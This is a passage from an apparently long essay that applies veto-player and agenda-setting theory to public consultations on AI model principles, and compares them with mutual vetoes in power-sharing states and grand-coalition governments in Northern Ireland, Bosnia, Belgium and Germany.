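The winset shows which proposals could pass, but someone has to choose one of them. The standard model of this choice comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). One player proposes a policy on a line, and another accepts it or vetoes it, which keeps the status quo. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) gives a simple version with the status quo at 0. A vetoer with an ideal point of 20 prefers anything between 0 and 40 to the status quo, so a proposer who wants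 80 can get almost 40.

With the model's caution currently at 10, the group at 20 would propose 20 if it drafted the proposal, and would get exactly what it wanted. The groups at 40 and 80 would each propose a little under 30. If the current setting were 0, those two groups could propose almost 40, so a worse default gives the drafter more room. With the setting at 30, it doesn't matter who drafts, because no proposal can pass. Tsebelis makes the general point that control of the agenda matters less as policy becomes harder to change.

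A veto alone is thus a limited power. Tsebelis traces this point to the Roman historian Livy, who wrote that the tribunes of the common people could only protest with their vetoes while the other party ran the government. A company that consults the public often has more power than any opinion group, because it writes some of the opening statements, decides which proposals to remove, and can decline to train a model on the result. That last power makes the company a veto player too. If it wanted caution at 12, it would have the same effect as the fourth group in the example.

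A vetoer may reject a proposal it prefers to the status quo in the hope of a better one. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) considers this kind of bargaining when the proposer can try again after a veto but does not know exactly what the vetoer wants. With caution at 10, the group at 20 might reject 28 and wait for someone to offer 20. This strategy is better suited to a president negotiating with Congress than to thousands of strangers voting separately on a website.

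Majority rule does not solve the problem of agenda control. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) concludes that agenda setters can have dictatorial power if they make each new proposal in light of the current default and can keep finding one that improves their own position and still passes. It adds that agenda setters gain from linking unrelated issues or attaching payments to a policy. No such proposal exists when the default is in the unanimity core. A group veto can therefore stop a developer from steering the public through a series of narrow majorities, but it also blocks changes most people want.

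### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's default

In the examples so far, no vote affects a later one. But developers revise value specifications, and a principle that passes this year is part of the existing text next year. Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, study this kind of bargaining, in which each agreement becomes the next status quo and the players' preferences change over time. They find that the players disagree more often than they would if their decisions did not affect the next status quo.

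In an invented case, two groups both want a model to refuse certain requests about banking during a wave of AI-assisted fraud. The strict rule is worth 3 points to each group in the year of the emergency. In each later year, the first group loses 1 point from the rule and the second gains 1. If the rule lapses after the first year, both groups approve it. If it stays until both agree to remove it, the second group will veto its removal. The first group would then gain 3 points during the emergency and lose 10 over the next ten years, so it vetoes the rule from the start, even though it would benefit from the rule during the emergency.

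The underlying disagreement can be small. Even if the rule left the first group only 0.1 points a year worse off after the emergency, the group would still reject it if it weighted every year equally and looked more than thirty years ahead. Dziuda and Loeper show that under certain conditions, even players with almost identical preferences can reach complete gridlock if they are patient enough. They think this may explain why legislators sometimes react slowly to economic shocks.

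The mechanism works only if voters think about future rounds, and participants in a one-off consultation may not. It would matter more if a developer used the same veto for every revision and organized groups learned that a temporary concession could become permanent. Since models and their uses change quickly, a specification might then become outdated even when the groups agree about what to do now.

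*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) notes a less pessimistic result in some earlier work, where players with a changing status quo make moderate demands. But that moderation depends on punishments that waste some of what the players could have shared, and the paper's own model rules such punishments out. Opinion groups that exist only as clusters in a dataset would also find it hard to organize them.

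### Trades across issues

Groups can sometimes escape a deadlock by negotiating over two issues together. Suppose a model has one caution setting for medical questions and another for political questions, both currently at 50. Group A wants 20 on medicine and 60 on politics, while group B wants 60 on medicine and 20 on politics. Each current setting lies between the groups' preferred values, so at least one group would veto any change to just one setting.

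A group's score for an option is the sum of the squared gaps between the option's settings and the group's ideals on the two issues. The group prefers options with lower scores.

| Proposal | Medical setting | Political setting | Group A's dissatisfaction | Group B's dissatisfaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep both settings | 50 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lower only the medical setting | 40 | 50 | 500 | 1,300 |
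| Lower only the political setting | 50 | 40 | 1,300 | 500 |
| Lower both | 40 | 40 | 800 | 800 |

Group B vetoes the medical change and group A vetoes the political change, but both would accept the two changes as a package. Each group concedes on the issue where the current setting is close to its ideal and gains on the issue where the setting is far from it.

If participants vote on each principle separately, the trade fails even when both groups understand it. Suppose A approves the political change in the hope that B will approve the medical one. B's dissatisfaction is then 800 if it approves the medical change, but 500 if it rejects it. Each group does better by rejecting the change it dislikes, whatever the other does, so both reject and the settings stay at 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both groups would be better off if both approved.

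Legislators can often enforce such bargains because they know each other, negotiate through party leaders, and will need each other's votes again. On Polis, participants may not know which group they belong to, and no one can promise anything on its behalf. Asking them the same question again doesn't help. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) proves that if a party gains more from vetoing an unchanged proposal than from going along with it, repetition cannot make it go along forever, however much it cares about the future.

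Trades can also protect minorities under majority rule. *Simple Majority Voting*, another chapter by Buchanan and Tullock, explains how a minority that cares intensely about one issue can win it by giving up votes on others. A yes-or-no vote on each principle gives the minority no way to offer such a trade or to show that it cares about one principle far more than the rest.

Tsebelis deliberately leaves promises about other issues out of his theory. If players could make them, he says, almost any outcome might become acceptable to everyone, and systematic analysis would be impossible. His predictions of deadlock should therefore fit a parliament where members make deals less well than a consultation that scores each principle separately. A ballot on whole packages of principles would allow some trades again, but it would also give whoever assembled the packages more power over the result.

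Side payments, the remedy in the smoking factory example, seem harder to use here. An opinion group has no treasury and no agreed way to divide money among its members. Many people would also refuse to sell their approval of a principle about abortion or religion, and the public would probably see a developer's payment for it as a bribe.

Vague wording can take the place of a trade. Suppose the status quo sets caution at 30 and the three groups' ideals are 20, 40 and 80. No precise new number can win over all three groups, but they might all accept a principle of "appropriate caution" because the first could read it as 25, the second as 40 and the third as 60. Each would then think it had improved on the status quo.

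## How mutual vetoes have worked in power-sharing states

Several countries have let ethnic, religious or linguistic communities block laws for decades, though opinion groups in an online vote are a new kind of veto player. A power-sharing state guarantees its main communities a place in government and often gives each a mutual veto, the right to block decisions that affect its vital interests. Political scientists call such states consociational, a term Arend Lijphart introduced in the late 1960s. Lijphart also recommended a grand coalition, a government that includes the main parties of all the major communities. Herenda (2020), in *Minority Vetoes in Consociational Democracies*, explains that a community in such a coalition might still want a veto because its partners can outvote it on the matters it cares about most.

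Lijphart expected communities to use their vetoes rarely, for three reasons he gave in a 1977 passage quoted in McCulloch's *The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems* (2017). A minority that vetoes too often invites the other side to do the same. Having a veto makes a community feel secure, so it has less need to use the veto. And every community can see that unrestrained vetoes would lead to policy immobilism, in which policy goes unchanged for a long time because the actors who must agree don't.

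All three reasons depend on leaders who decide when to use a veto and who will have to deal with each other again. Under group-aware consensus, the veto follows from the formula, so nobody decides when to use it. The closest political parallels are therefore rules that check each community's votes automatically, and Lijphart's argument for restraint is weaker for such rules.

### Who can block what

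Lijphart said little about how to design a veto, and states have designed them very differently. The table covers six procedures in five countries.

| Procedure | Who can block or delay a proposal | Subjects | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland: petition of concern | Any 30 members of the Assembly can demand a cross-community vote | Any | The proposal needs support from both unionists and nationalists |
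| Bosnia: vital national interest | Three of the five delegates of one people in the upper house | Any | If another people objects, a commission and then the Constitutional Court consider the case |
| Bosnia: entity voting | Two thirds of the members from either of the country's two regions | Any | Parliamentary leaders seek a compromise before the final vote |
| Belgium: alarm bell | Three quarters of a language group in either house | Any except budgets and laws that already need a special majority | The government gives an opinion within 30 days, and the house votes again |
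| North Macedonia: double majority | Half of the voting members from minority communities | A fixed list, including language, education and symbols | The bill fails |
| Burundi: qualified majority | Enough members to deny the bill its required majority | Any | The bill fails |

In Northern Ireland and Belgium, and under Bosnia's vital-interest procedure, a group has to start the process. The other three rules apply automatically.

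McCulloch also sorts vetoes by what they cover and who can use them. A permissive veto covers any subject, while a restrictive veto covers only subjects listed in advance. A corporate veto belongs to groups named in the constitution, while a liberal veto is open to any group with enough votes. Group-aware consensus on Polis is a permissive veto and closer to the liberal type, because Polis derives the groups from participants' votes. The fixed demographic segments that Konya and colleagues used on Remesh are closer to the corporate type.

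### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 set up an Assembly in which unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, share power with nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Each member registers as unionist, nationalist or other. Once members sign a petition of concern, a proposal needs either a majority of the Assembly, including a majority of each bloc, or 60 percent of the Assembly, including at least 40 percent of each bloc. Members registered as "other" can sign petitions, but the rules don't require their consent as a bloc.

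The number of petitions grew quickly. McCulloch counts 7 in the first Assembly, which ended with a suspension in 2002, then 33 on 21 topics in the 2007–11 term and 118 on 33 topics in the 2011–16 term. The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years* gives a slightly lower figure for the last term. In the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Petitions of Concern* (2013), an Assembly researcher told a committee that members had tabled 56 petitions by March 2013, so about 100 more came in the following three years.

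Much of the growth occurred because one party won enough seats to petition alone. In the first Assembly, no party had the 30 seats needed to do so. According to The Detail's *Petition of concern*, the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) won 38 of the 108 seats in 2011, and Sinn Féin, the largest nationalist party, won 29. The DUP also held about two thirds of the unionist seats, so a proposal it opposed could not get the 40 percent unionist support required by even the easier of the two routes. With 35 percent of the Assembly, the DUP could therefore force a cross-community vote and ensure that the proposal failed. Sinn Féin was just as dominant among nationalists but needed one more signature to force the vote.

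In Northern Ireland's first Assembly, the DUP co-sponsored one petition of concern. In the 2011–16 term it signed more than 70, most of them alone. In practice, the veto belonged to the DUP, the largest unionist party, as much as to the unionist community. Lijphart's hope that mutual fear would restrain both sides also fits poorly here, because only one party could use the veto on its own.

These totals exaggerate the number of laws affected. Schwartz (2014), in *Petitions of Concern*, points out that most petitions targeted divisive motions with no immediate legal effect, such as those about the Union flag, the display of Easter lilies (a republican emblem) in the parliament buildings, and which national football team a player may join. By March 2013, 24 petitions had concerned bills, but only eight bills were involved because members often tabled several petitions against different parts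 of the same bill. Schwartz adds that the Assembly had passed 86 laws since 2007, only 15 fewer than the Scottish Parliament, which has wider powers and no comparable veto.

The comparison with Scotland suggests that the Assembly could function, but it is weak evidence about what the veto prevented. The two parliaments face different disputes, and a count of laws does not show what was in them. If a petition removes an important clause from a bill and the rest passes, the bill is still counted.

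Parties also used petitions against major legislation soon after Schwartz wrote. In 2015, the DUP tabled 46 petitions against amendments to the Welfare Reform Bill, a proposal to change the benefits system. Sinn Féin, the SDLP (the smaller nationalist party) and the Greens tabled two joint petitions. McCulloch describes tit-for-tat vetoes over welfare reform for most of 2014 and 2015. Fear of retaliation did not stop either side from using its veto, and the British and Irish governments had to help negotiate a wider agreement that included welfare reform.

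A petition against an amendment protected the bill as drafted, while a petition against the whole bill protected existing law. The DUP's 46 petitions were against amendments, so they protected a proposed change to the law from revision. A veto on single amendments favors whoever wrote the draft, in addition to any advantage it gives current policy.

Same-sex marriage provides a clearer case of status-quo bias. Sinn Féin and other parties brought five motions on it in the 2011–16 term, and the DUP petitioned against all five. In November 2015 a majority of members supported the motion, but it failed because of the petition. The motion would not have changed the law by itself, so it counts as symbolic, like Schwartz's examples of flags and lilies. However, a minister who has seen a petition defeat a motion has little reason to draft a bill on the same subject, so some petitions against symbolic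 motions may also have prevented legislation.

Petitions did not always favor conservatives. In 2013, Sinn Féin, the Greens and the cross-community Alliance Party petitioned against an amendment that would have further criminalized abortion. The SDLP and most unionists supported it. The veto prevented a stricter law, as we would expect from Tsebelis's theory.

After 2015, no petition succeeded until 12 January 2026, when one defeated a motion in the Assembly, according to the magazine agendaNi. This gap is poor evidence that the parties learned restraint, because the DUP fell below 30 seats, the Assembly shrank to 90 members while the number of signatures required stayed the same, and the Assembly did not sit for long stretches.

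The 2026 case also concerned a motion with no legal or procedural effect, a type that a 2022 act was meant to exempt from petitions. According to *O'Toole* (2026), a statement from the SDLP's leader in the Assembly, the deputy speaker confirmed that the Assembly had not yet introduced the standing orders that the reforms needed. The human rights group CAJ had found a similar gap in *Implementing the 'Petition of Concern'* (2018), arguing that the Good Friday Agreement required a special committee to examine each petition and that the Assembly had never put this into practice.

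### Bosnia's two vetoes

The 1995 Dayton Agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia and Herzegovina, recognized three "constituent peoples": Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. It also divided the country into two regions, called entities. Republika Srpska is mostly Serb, and the Federation is mostly Bosniak and Croat. The central parliament has one veto based on the peoples and another based on the entities.

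The peoples' veto operates in the upper house, where each people has five delegates. Any three of the five can declare that a proposal would destroy a vital interest of their people. If most of another people's delegates object, a commission with one member from each people has five days to settle the dispute. If the commission fails, the Constitutional Court decides whether a vital interest is at issue and whether the proposal threatens it. The constitution does not define "vital interest", so the court has defined it case by case.

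McCulloch counts nine disputes that reached the courts between 1996 and 2013. The judges found a threat to Bosniak interests in three, including disputes over proposals on refugees and citizens' residence, and a threat to Croat interests in one, over higher education. *Of veto players and entity-voting* (Bahtić-Kunrath, 2011) found only one use of the procedure between 2006 and 2010. Bosniak delegates invoked it against a non-binding resolution that asked for legislation to allow a Croat public broadcaster, and the court ruled against them.

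Bosnia's sparing use of this veto may not show the restraint that Lijphart expected, because politicians had an easier way to block a law. Under entity voting, the majority for a bill should include at least a third of the votes from each entity. If it does not, the leaders of the house have three days to find a compromise. After that, the bill can pass by an ordinary majority unless two thirds of the members from either entity vote against it.

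In the upper house, this means four of the five delegates from Republika Srpska, all of them Serbs, can stop any bill. Seven of the ten delegates from the Federation can also do so, but its five Bosniaks and five Croats each need votes from the other group to block a bill through entity voting. Delegates do not have to declare that a vital interest is in danger, and no court examines their reasons.

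Bahtić-Kunrath studied bills in the 2006–10 parliament and found that most failures came at first reading because of entity voting. Zdeb (2023), in *Doomed to Fail?*, reports that parliament passed 170 bills in that term and rejected 130, some for reasons other than entity voting. Together, the two findings suggest that entity voting stopped dozens of bills in a period when delegates used the vital-interest procedure once.

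Of those bills, 173 came from the Council of Ministers. Parliament rejected 49 of them, more than a quarter, even though all three peoples are represented in that cabinet. Bahtić-Kunrath also found severe obstacles to legislation connected with Bosnia's European Partnership, part of its preparation for closer ties with the European Union, and concluded that entity voting was an important reason the status quo persisted. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, has described Bosnia's vetoes as "systematically abused".

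The rule alone cannot explain how much the parliament achieved, however, because output varied widely while the vetoes stayed in place.

| Term | Bills passed | Bills rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2002–06 | 229 | Not given | Not given |
| 2006–10 | 170 | 130 | 43% |
| 2010–14 | 85 | 67 | 44% |
| 2014–18 | 59 (14 new laws and 45 amendments) | Not given | Not given |

In the most productive term, the coalition was more moderate and the High Representative, an international official with the power to impose laws, was especially active. Zdeb attributes the later decline to party leaders who gain more from confrontation than from compromise and who bend the rules to suit themselves. This fits Tsebelis's theory, in which the voting rule determines who must agree, but the size of the winset (the set of policies that could replace the status quo) also depends on how far apart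 those players are.

The vetoes have also helped preserve the constitution that contains them. In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Bosnia discriminated against people outside the three constituent peoples, including Jews and Roma, by barring them from the presidency and the upper house. Thirteen years later, according to Zdeb, Bosnians were still waiting for the reform that the judgment required. These minorities also have no delegates who could use the vital-interest veto on their behalf.

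Serb representatives, mainly from the dominant party in Republika Srpska, have boycotted the central institutions since the summer of 2021 to obstruct decisions. A group that can prevent a vote by staying away has less need to use its veto, so the number of formal vetoes could fall while obstruction gets worse.

### Belgium, North Macedonia and Burundi

Belgium's alarm bell procedure seems to fit Lijphart's prediction best, since the country's language groups have used it only twice. To use it, three quarters of the Dutch-speaking or French-speaking members of a house must sign a motion explaining how a bill could gravely damage relations between the communities. In the lower house as Herenda describes it, that means 67 of 89 Dutch speakers or 46 of 61 French speakers. A group can do this only once per bill. Parliament suspends the bill while the cabinet, where the two main communities have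 equal numbers and decide by consensus, prepares its opinion. The house can then pass the bill anyway.

Haymond (2020), in *Minority Vetoes in Consociational Legislatures*, credits this restraint to the high threshold, the need to give reasons, and Belgium's federal system, which leaves many sensitive decisions to the regions and language communities. Belgium also has a veto that applies automatically, because laws on the organization and powers of the regions and communities need two thirds of all votes and a majority in each language group. Herenda treats the alarm bell as a backup to this rule. A count of two uses therefore leaves out the subjects on which a group veto matters most. It also does not show how serious the consequences of a use can be. Herenda connects the alarm bell with the fall of a Belgian government in 2010.

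North Macedonia's double-majority rule dates from a 2001 agreement that recognized the rights of ethnic Albanians and other minorities. Bills on certain subjects need a majority of the whole parliament and a majority of the votes from members who belong to minority communities. These subjects include culture, language, education, identity documents, symbols, local elections and municipal boundaries. Haymond found little information on how the veto has worked, so the lack of recorded abuse is weak evidence that it hasn't been abused.

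The design protects smaller minorities only where their interests overlap with those of the largest minority. In a passage McCulloch quotes from *Minority Veto Rights in Power Sharing Systems*, Kelleher (2005) observes that the smaller minorities can never veto a law without support from ethnic Albanians. A sixth faction on Polis, which has to share an opinion group with others, would be in much the same position.

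Burundi's rules fix the legislature at 60 percent Hutu and 40 percent Tutsi and require qualified majorities. If a bill needs two thirds of the votes, for example, a united Tutsi bloc can stop it without any special procedure. McCulloch and Vandeginste (2019), in *Veto power and power-sharing*, examined Burundi's vetoes from 2000 to 2018. Herenda draws on their study to warn that minorities can lose their voice, and eventually their constitutional protection, when the groups with a veto are not fixed in advance.

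A numerical veto can fail if the members of a minority do not vote together. A party that depends mostly on Hutu voters could fill some of the Tutsi seats with its own candidates, and the remaining Tutsi members might then be too few to block anything. Clustering has a similar weakness, because people from a vulnerable minority may disagree about most statements and end up in different opinion groups. None of those groups would then veto a principle merely because it harmed the minority.

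### Protective and blocking use

What groups use a veto for matters more than how often they use it. Political scientists distinguish protective use, in which a community defends itself with the veto as a last resort, from blocking use, in which it harms other minorities or halts lawmaking. The formal rules, informal ways of settling disputes, and the wider political climate all influence which use prevails, so the same procedure can work well in one decade and badly in the next.

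McCulloch studied how Northern Ireland's parties had used petitions by reading Assembly debates, interviewing members and comparing the petitions' topics with the vital interests that restrictive vetoes usually cover. In the 2011–16 term, about 70 percent of the topics concerned such interests, including an Irish-language school and whether driving licenses should carry the Union flag. Another 12 percent concerned equality issues that were not specifically unionist or nationalist, including same-sex marriage, abortion and welfare reform. The remaining 18 percent were questionable, including local tax relief for amateur sports clubs and attempts by the DUP and Sinn Féin to block investigations into their own members.

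The record looks more protective when counted by topic than by petition. The Welfare Reform Bill was one of 33 topics but drew 48 of the 118 petitions, so at least 41 percent of petitions fell outside what McCulloch classes as vital interests. Neither count is fully reliable, because counting petitions gives more weight to disputes over bills with many amendments, while counting topics gives a dispute over welfare payments the same weight as one over a sports club's taxes.

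The classification also depends on the researcher's judgment, because the parties rarely justified their petitions as defending vital interests. The proposed A5 road, for example, is hard to classify because it was an infrastructure project but would also have improved the link between Derry and Dublin, which gave it a meaning for nationalists and unionists that other roads lack. Levy and O'Flynn (2024), in *Vetoes, Deadlock and Deliberative Umpiring*, argue that a veto gives parties a reason to present even mundane matters as vital interests, which makes deadlock more likely.

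Mutual vetoes protect the groups that hold them, but not necessarily other minorities, as the dispute over same-sex marriage in Northern Ireland shows. One DUP member told McCulloch that traditional marriage was a vital interest for most people in both communities. Sinn Féin saw same-sex couples as a minority suffering discrimination. The couples had no bloc of their own in the Assembly, so a community that objected to their marriages could use the veto, but they could not. A cross-faction veto on AI principles could have the same effect. An opinion group could reject a principle that protects, say, transgender users, who may be too few or too scattered to form a group with its own veto.

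McCulloch concludes that a permissive veto can still encourage moderation if it has a high threshold and requires a justification. Its main advantage over a fixed list of issues open to veto is that communities can respond to disputes nobody foresaw. Northern Ireland offers some evidence of moderation, since parties used petitions sparingly when they needed allies to sign them. But the parties' relations with each other and the issues before them changed over the same years, and McCulloch warns against drawing general conclusions from one fairly stable case.

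Limiting vetoes to listed subjects does not guarantee restraint either. Cyprus's 1960 constitution gave Greek and Turkish Cypriot legislators separate vetoes over a few matters, including taxes. Schwartz recounts how Turkish Cypriot members vetoed new tax laws in 1961 because they believed the government was too slow to fill the civil service posts reserved for their community. They were trying to trade their votes on taxes for faster appointments, but President Makarios, a Greek Cypriot, refused to bargain, and a political crisis followed.

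The Cypriot case is also a rare example of a veto that did not protect existing policy. The old tax laws were about to expire, so without an agreement the taxes would have had no legal basis. This gave the Turkish Cypriot members much more leverage than if the old laws had continued. Makarios responded by applying the expired laws anyway. A developer whose principles expired unless every group renewed them would give each group the same leverage, and might also be tempted to keep using the old text.

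These cases weakly support the subject hypothesis. In Northern Ireland, petitions mainly concerned language, symbols, the legacy of the conflict and the institutions of power-sharing, while much of the ordinary legislation passed, as we would expect if a group veto left a body of law with less contested content. In Bosnia, however, entity voting stopped many kinds of bills. When leaders have a general interest in weakening the central state, they may veto bills even on uncontroversial subjects.

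### Vetoes that leave no record

A veto also shapes proposals when nobody uses it. In the standard model of bargaining, a proposer who knows exactly what the vetoer will accept never makes a proposal that will fail, so no vetoes occur. A low number of vetoes might therefore mean that the groups agree about most things, that they restrain themselves, or that nobody bothers to propose what would fail.

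Northern Ireland has a lesser-known veto inside its government, where any three ministers can demand a cross-community vote. CAJ's *Briefing note on the NI Ministers Elections and PoC Bill* (2021) calls its recorded use the "tip of the iceberg", because ministers will not propose policies they know their colleagues will veto. Schwartz also concedes that nobody can know how far petitions have discouraged legislation. The favorable comparison with Scotland cannot settle the question, because neither country's statistics include proposals that ministers abandoned in private.

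CAJ also suspects that politicians switched from one veto to another. Early in the Assembly term that began after the 2017 election, ministers had already used the veto inside the government as often as in the whole 2011–16 term, while petitions had become harder to table. In Bosnia, too, politicians hardly used the vital-interest procedure because entity voting was easier. Counting uses of only one veto can therefore make politicians look restrained when they have switched to another.

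Bosnian politicians may also have stopped proposing bills that they expected to lose. Between the 2006–10 and 2010–14 terms, the number of bills parliament decided fell from 300 to 152, while the share it rejected barely changed, from 43 to 44 percent. Judged by the rejection rate alone, the vetoes would seem to have done about as much damage in both terms. The delay in forming a government could also explain the drop in bills, since the government proposes most of the country's laws and PACE noted that Bosnia still had no new government more than a year after the October 2010 election.

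A minister who expects a veto may drop a policy, or may consult the other community and return with a version that both can accept. McCulloch cites research by Koneska suggesting that threats to use a veto tend to produce accommodation, whereas actual use can be destabilizing. Researchers would need early drafts of policies, or interviews with the people who wrote them, to tell how often a threat led to a better compromise and how often it led to the policy being dropped.

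Expecting a veto should deter participants in a one-off Polis vote less than it deters members of a parliament. Most participants do not know which opinion groups will emerge, and they lose nothing by adding a statement that fails. But the organizers know that each principle will need every group's approval, so they may leave out of the opening statements any proposal they expect one group to reject. Those proposals would then not appear in the voting data.

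## Grand coalitions and the pace of policy change

Counts of vetoes leave out the policies that ministers drop because they expect a veto. Political scientists have therefore also counted the reforms that governments pass, to test whether they pass fewer when the parties that must agree are further apart on policy.

### Tests on laws and reforms

Tsebelis tested his theory on labor law in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999). He used an International Labour Organization (ILO) database and an encyclopedia of labor law to find laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. Only 75 counted as significant, an average of five per country.

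For each government, Tsebelis measured the distance on a left-right scale between the two veto players furthest apart. The measure ignores parties in between, since they should accept any change that both extremes prefer. Veto players include coalition parties, presidents with a veto, and upper houses that have a veto and a different party makeup. Governments whose veto players were further apart passed fewer significant laws, even after Tsebelis allowed for how long the governments lasted and how far their views differed from those of the previous government.

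This result depends on the type of cabinet. A minimal winning cabinet loses its majority if any party leaves. An oversized cabinet can lose at least one party and keep its majority, and a minority cabinet needs votes from parties outside it. When Tsebelis analyzed the three types separately, the effect was statistically significant only for minimal winning cabinets. With so few laws, that difference could have been due to chance.

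*Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) reports the same pattern in a much larger sample. The researchers read more than 1,000 reports on 13 countries and recorded about 5,600 reforms of social, labor, economic and tax policy from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. Across all governments taken together, ideological range made no clear difference, but in minimal winning cabinets the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year at the narrowest range to 14 at the widest.

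This is probably because a party can be in government without having a veto. In an oversized cabinet, the other parties can outvote a surplus member, and its threat to resign is weak because the government would survive. In a minority cabinet, the veto may belong to an opposition party that the measure doesn't count. A cross-faction veto rule requires every opinion group's approval, so minimal winning cabinets are the closest parallel.

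A count of reforms is a rough measure of change, since a small adjustment to unemployment benefits counts as much as a new tax system. The coders also recorded only concrete measures, so a divided cabinet that issued many vague promises would look inactive. Veto players are one of several influences on the number of reforms. A recession added three or four reforms a year, and governments whose views were furthest from their predecessors' passed about 25 a year, compared with 18 for those whose views were closest.

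Angelova and colleagues report mixed results from other tests. In Italy, parliament passed fewer laws when more parties were in government, but that count included minor laws as well as major ones. In Ireland, ideological range had only a marginal effect on the number of significant bills between 1949 and 2000. Ideological range also had no clear effect on whether 17 democracies ratified 52 ILO conventions. In *Constraining Ministerial Power*, Becher studied the direction of policy instead of the number of laws. He found that in 20 industrial democracies between 1973 and 2000, ministers moved unemployment insurance and job protection toward their own party's aims only when the veto players were ideologically close.

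*How Reform Happens* (Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer, 2026) uses a newer dataset that includes failed attempts. It covers 3,590 attempts to reform business regulation in 189 countries between 2005 and 2022. The paper compares legal reforms, which need an act of parliament, with technological ones, such as online tax returns, which an agency can usually introduce under existing law. In rich countries, 95 percent of technological attempts and 80 percent of legal ones succeeded. More people can veto a legal reform, which could explain the gap, but legal reforms may also be more controversial.

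Rich countries also attempted more reforms than poor ones and completed a larger share of them. Djankov and colleagues suggest that rich countries may be better at compensating those who lose from reform, although the data cannot separate this from their other advantages. The success rates do not show delays, because a reform that failed several times before passing counts as a single success.

### Large reforms under grand coalitions

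From 2005 to 2009, Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) governed Germany in a grand coalition with their main rivals, the Social Democrats (SPD). They raised the retirement age to 67 and the standard rate of value added tax (VAT) from 16 to 19 percent, even though reform should be hard for a grand coalition, whose parties are far apart and usually can't govern without each other. According to the ifo Institute's *The Merkel Era* (2021), the coalition also cut the tax on corporate profits from 38 to 30 percent in 2008 and introduced the debt brake, a constitutional limit on government borrowing, in 2009.

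The VAT increase is hard to explain if coalition partners settle between their starting positions. The CDU had campaigned for 18 percent and the SPD against any increase, yet they agreed on 19. The rise was part of a package. The Robert Schuman Foundation reported that the parties also raised the top rate of income tax from 42 to 45 percent for people earning more than 250,000 euros, and planned to spend about 25 billion euros on growth and employment. Each party could accept a tax it disliked because the package gave it something else.

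The coalition had less success with health care. The SPD wanted one insurance system for everyone, with contributions based on income, while the CDU wanted a flat premium. The two parties created a central health fund compatible with either system and left the choice to a later government.

Observers disagree about the coalition's overall record. The *German Politics* issue *Actors, Structures and Strategies* concludes that the coalition overcame gridlock and made major policy changes. Christian Schweiger finds little fundamental change and argues that voters' disappointment helped the smaller parties in 2009. *The Balance Sheet of the Grand Coalition* (German History in Documents and Images, 2009) finds the spirit of radical reform only in the higher retirement age. The Sustainable Governance Indicators (2009), a series of expert country reports, describe the coalition's reforms as less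 far-reaching than those of the previous SPD-Green government under Gerhard Schröder.

That comparison is a poor test of adding a veto player. Schröder's government often needed the CDU/CSU's votes in the upper house, so the opposition already had a veto over many laws. The grand coalition brought that veto player into the cabinet. It also had the two-thirds majorities needed to change the constitution, which a smaller coalition could have obtained only with the opposition's help. Those majorities made the debt brake possible, but the two-thirds requirement also made it hard to undo. In March 2025, the CDU/CSU and the SPD needed the Greens' votes to loosen it.

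Which parties are in a coalition can matter more than how many there are. Tsebelis cites research by Kathleen Bawn on Germany's first grand coalition, which the CDU/CSU and SPD formed in 1966. Spending on the SPD's priorities rose considerably after it joined the government. It stayed level after 1969, when the SPD led a coalition with the liberal FDP, even though the SPD was the senior partner. Bawn attributes this to the FDP's desire to limit spending, whereas the CDU/CSU had been willing to let some of it grow.

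Coalition partners can also avoid deadlock by funding each other's priorities. *Big Cabinets, Big Governments?*, by Schniewind, Freitag and Vatter, found that German states with more years of grand coalition spent more per person on internal security. But Germany has only 16 states, so one or two could account for the result, and high spending does not necessarily mean that policy changed.

Austria's grand coalitions produced both a major policy change and a long-lasting arrangement that suited the parties in power. The Social Democrats had long considered membership of the European Community incompatible with Austria's neutrality. They softened this position in talks with the conservative People's Party in 1986, after an election campaign in which membership had not been an issue, and Austria joined the European Union in 1995. For decades, however, the same two parties divided public-sector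 jobs between their supporters, a system known as Proporz that neither had much reason to end because both benefited from it.

Negotiating before taking office seems to be part of why some coalitions are productive and others deadlock. *Managing Grand Coalitions* reports that the coalition agreement already contained most of the key decisions of 2005–09, and that the leaders met more often in a special committee when conflict increased. *Coalition agreements and governments' policy-making productivity*, which covers 1978 to 2017, finds that written agreements reduce the harm ideological conflict does to a government's output of reforms.

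Lindvall's *Reform Capacity* describes two ways to achieve reforms that benefit society as a whole. A government with concentrated power can ignore the losers, while one that shares power can compensate them. Andersson and Lindvall (2018) conclude from a formal model that single-party governments usually manage crises better, but that governments of several parties are more likely to invest in the future. Helm and Neugart (2013) suggest that a mixed government might also succeed because voters who cannot judge a reform themselves may trust it more if parties with different interests both support it.

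### Slow lawmaking and missing governments

A cabinet that takes three years to agree on a pension law is slow, but it can still pass budgets and respond to emergencies. Some power-sharing systems have failed more severely and left their countries without a fully functioning government.

| Place | Period | What was missing | Who made decisions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland | 11 February to 30 May 2000 | Executive and Assembly | British ministers |
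| Northern Ireland | 14 October 2002 to 8 May 2007 | Executive and Assembly | British ministers |
| Northern Ireland | 9 January 2017 to 11 January 2020 | A full executive | Mostly civil servants |
| Northern Ireland | 3 February 2022 to 3 February 2024 | A full executive | Caretaker ministers, then civil servants |
| Belgium | 13 June 2010 to 6 December 2011 | A new federal government | The outgoing government |
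| Belgium | 26 May 2019 to 1 October 2020 | A majority federal government | The outgoing government, then a minority one |
| Lebanon | 25 May 2014 to 31 October 2016 | A president | The cabinet |
| Lebanon | 31 October 2022 to 9 January 2025 | A president | A caretaker cabinet |

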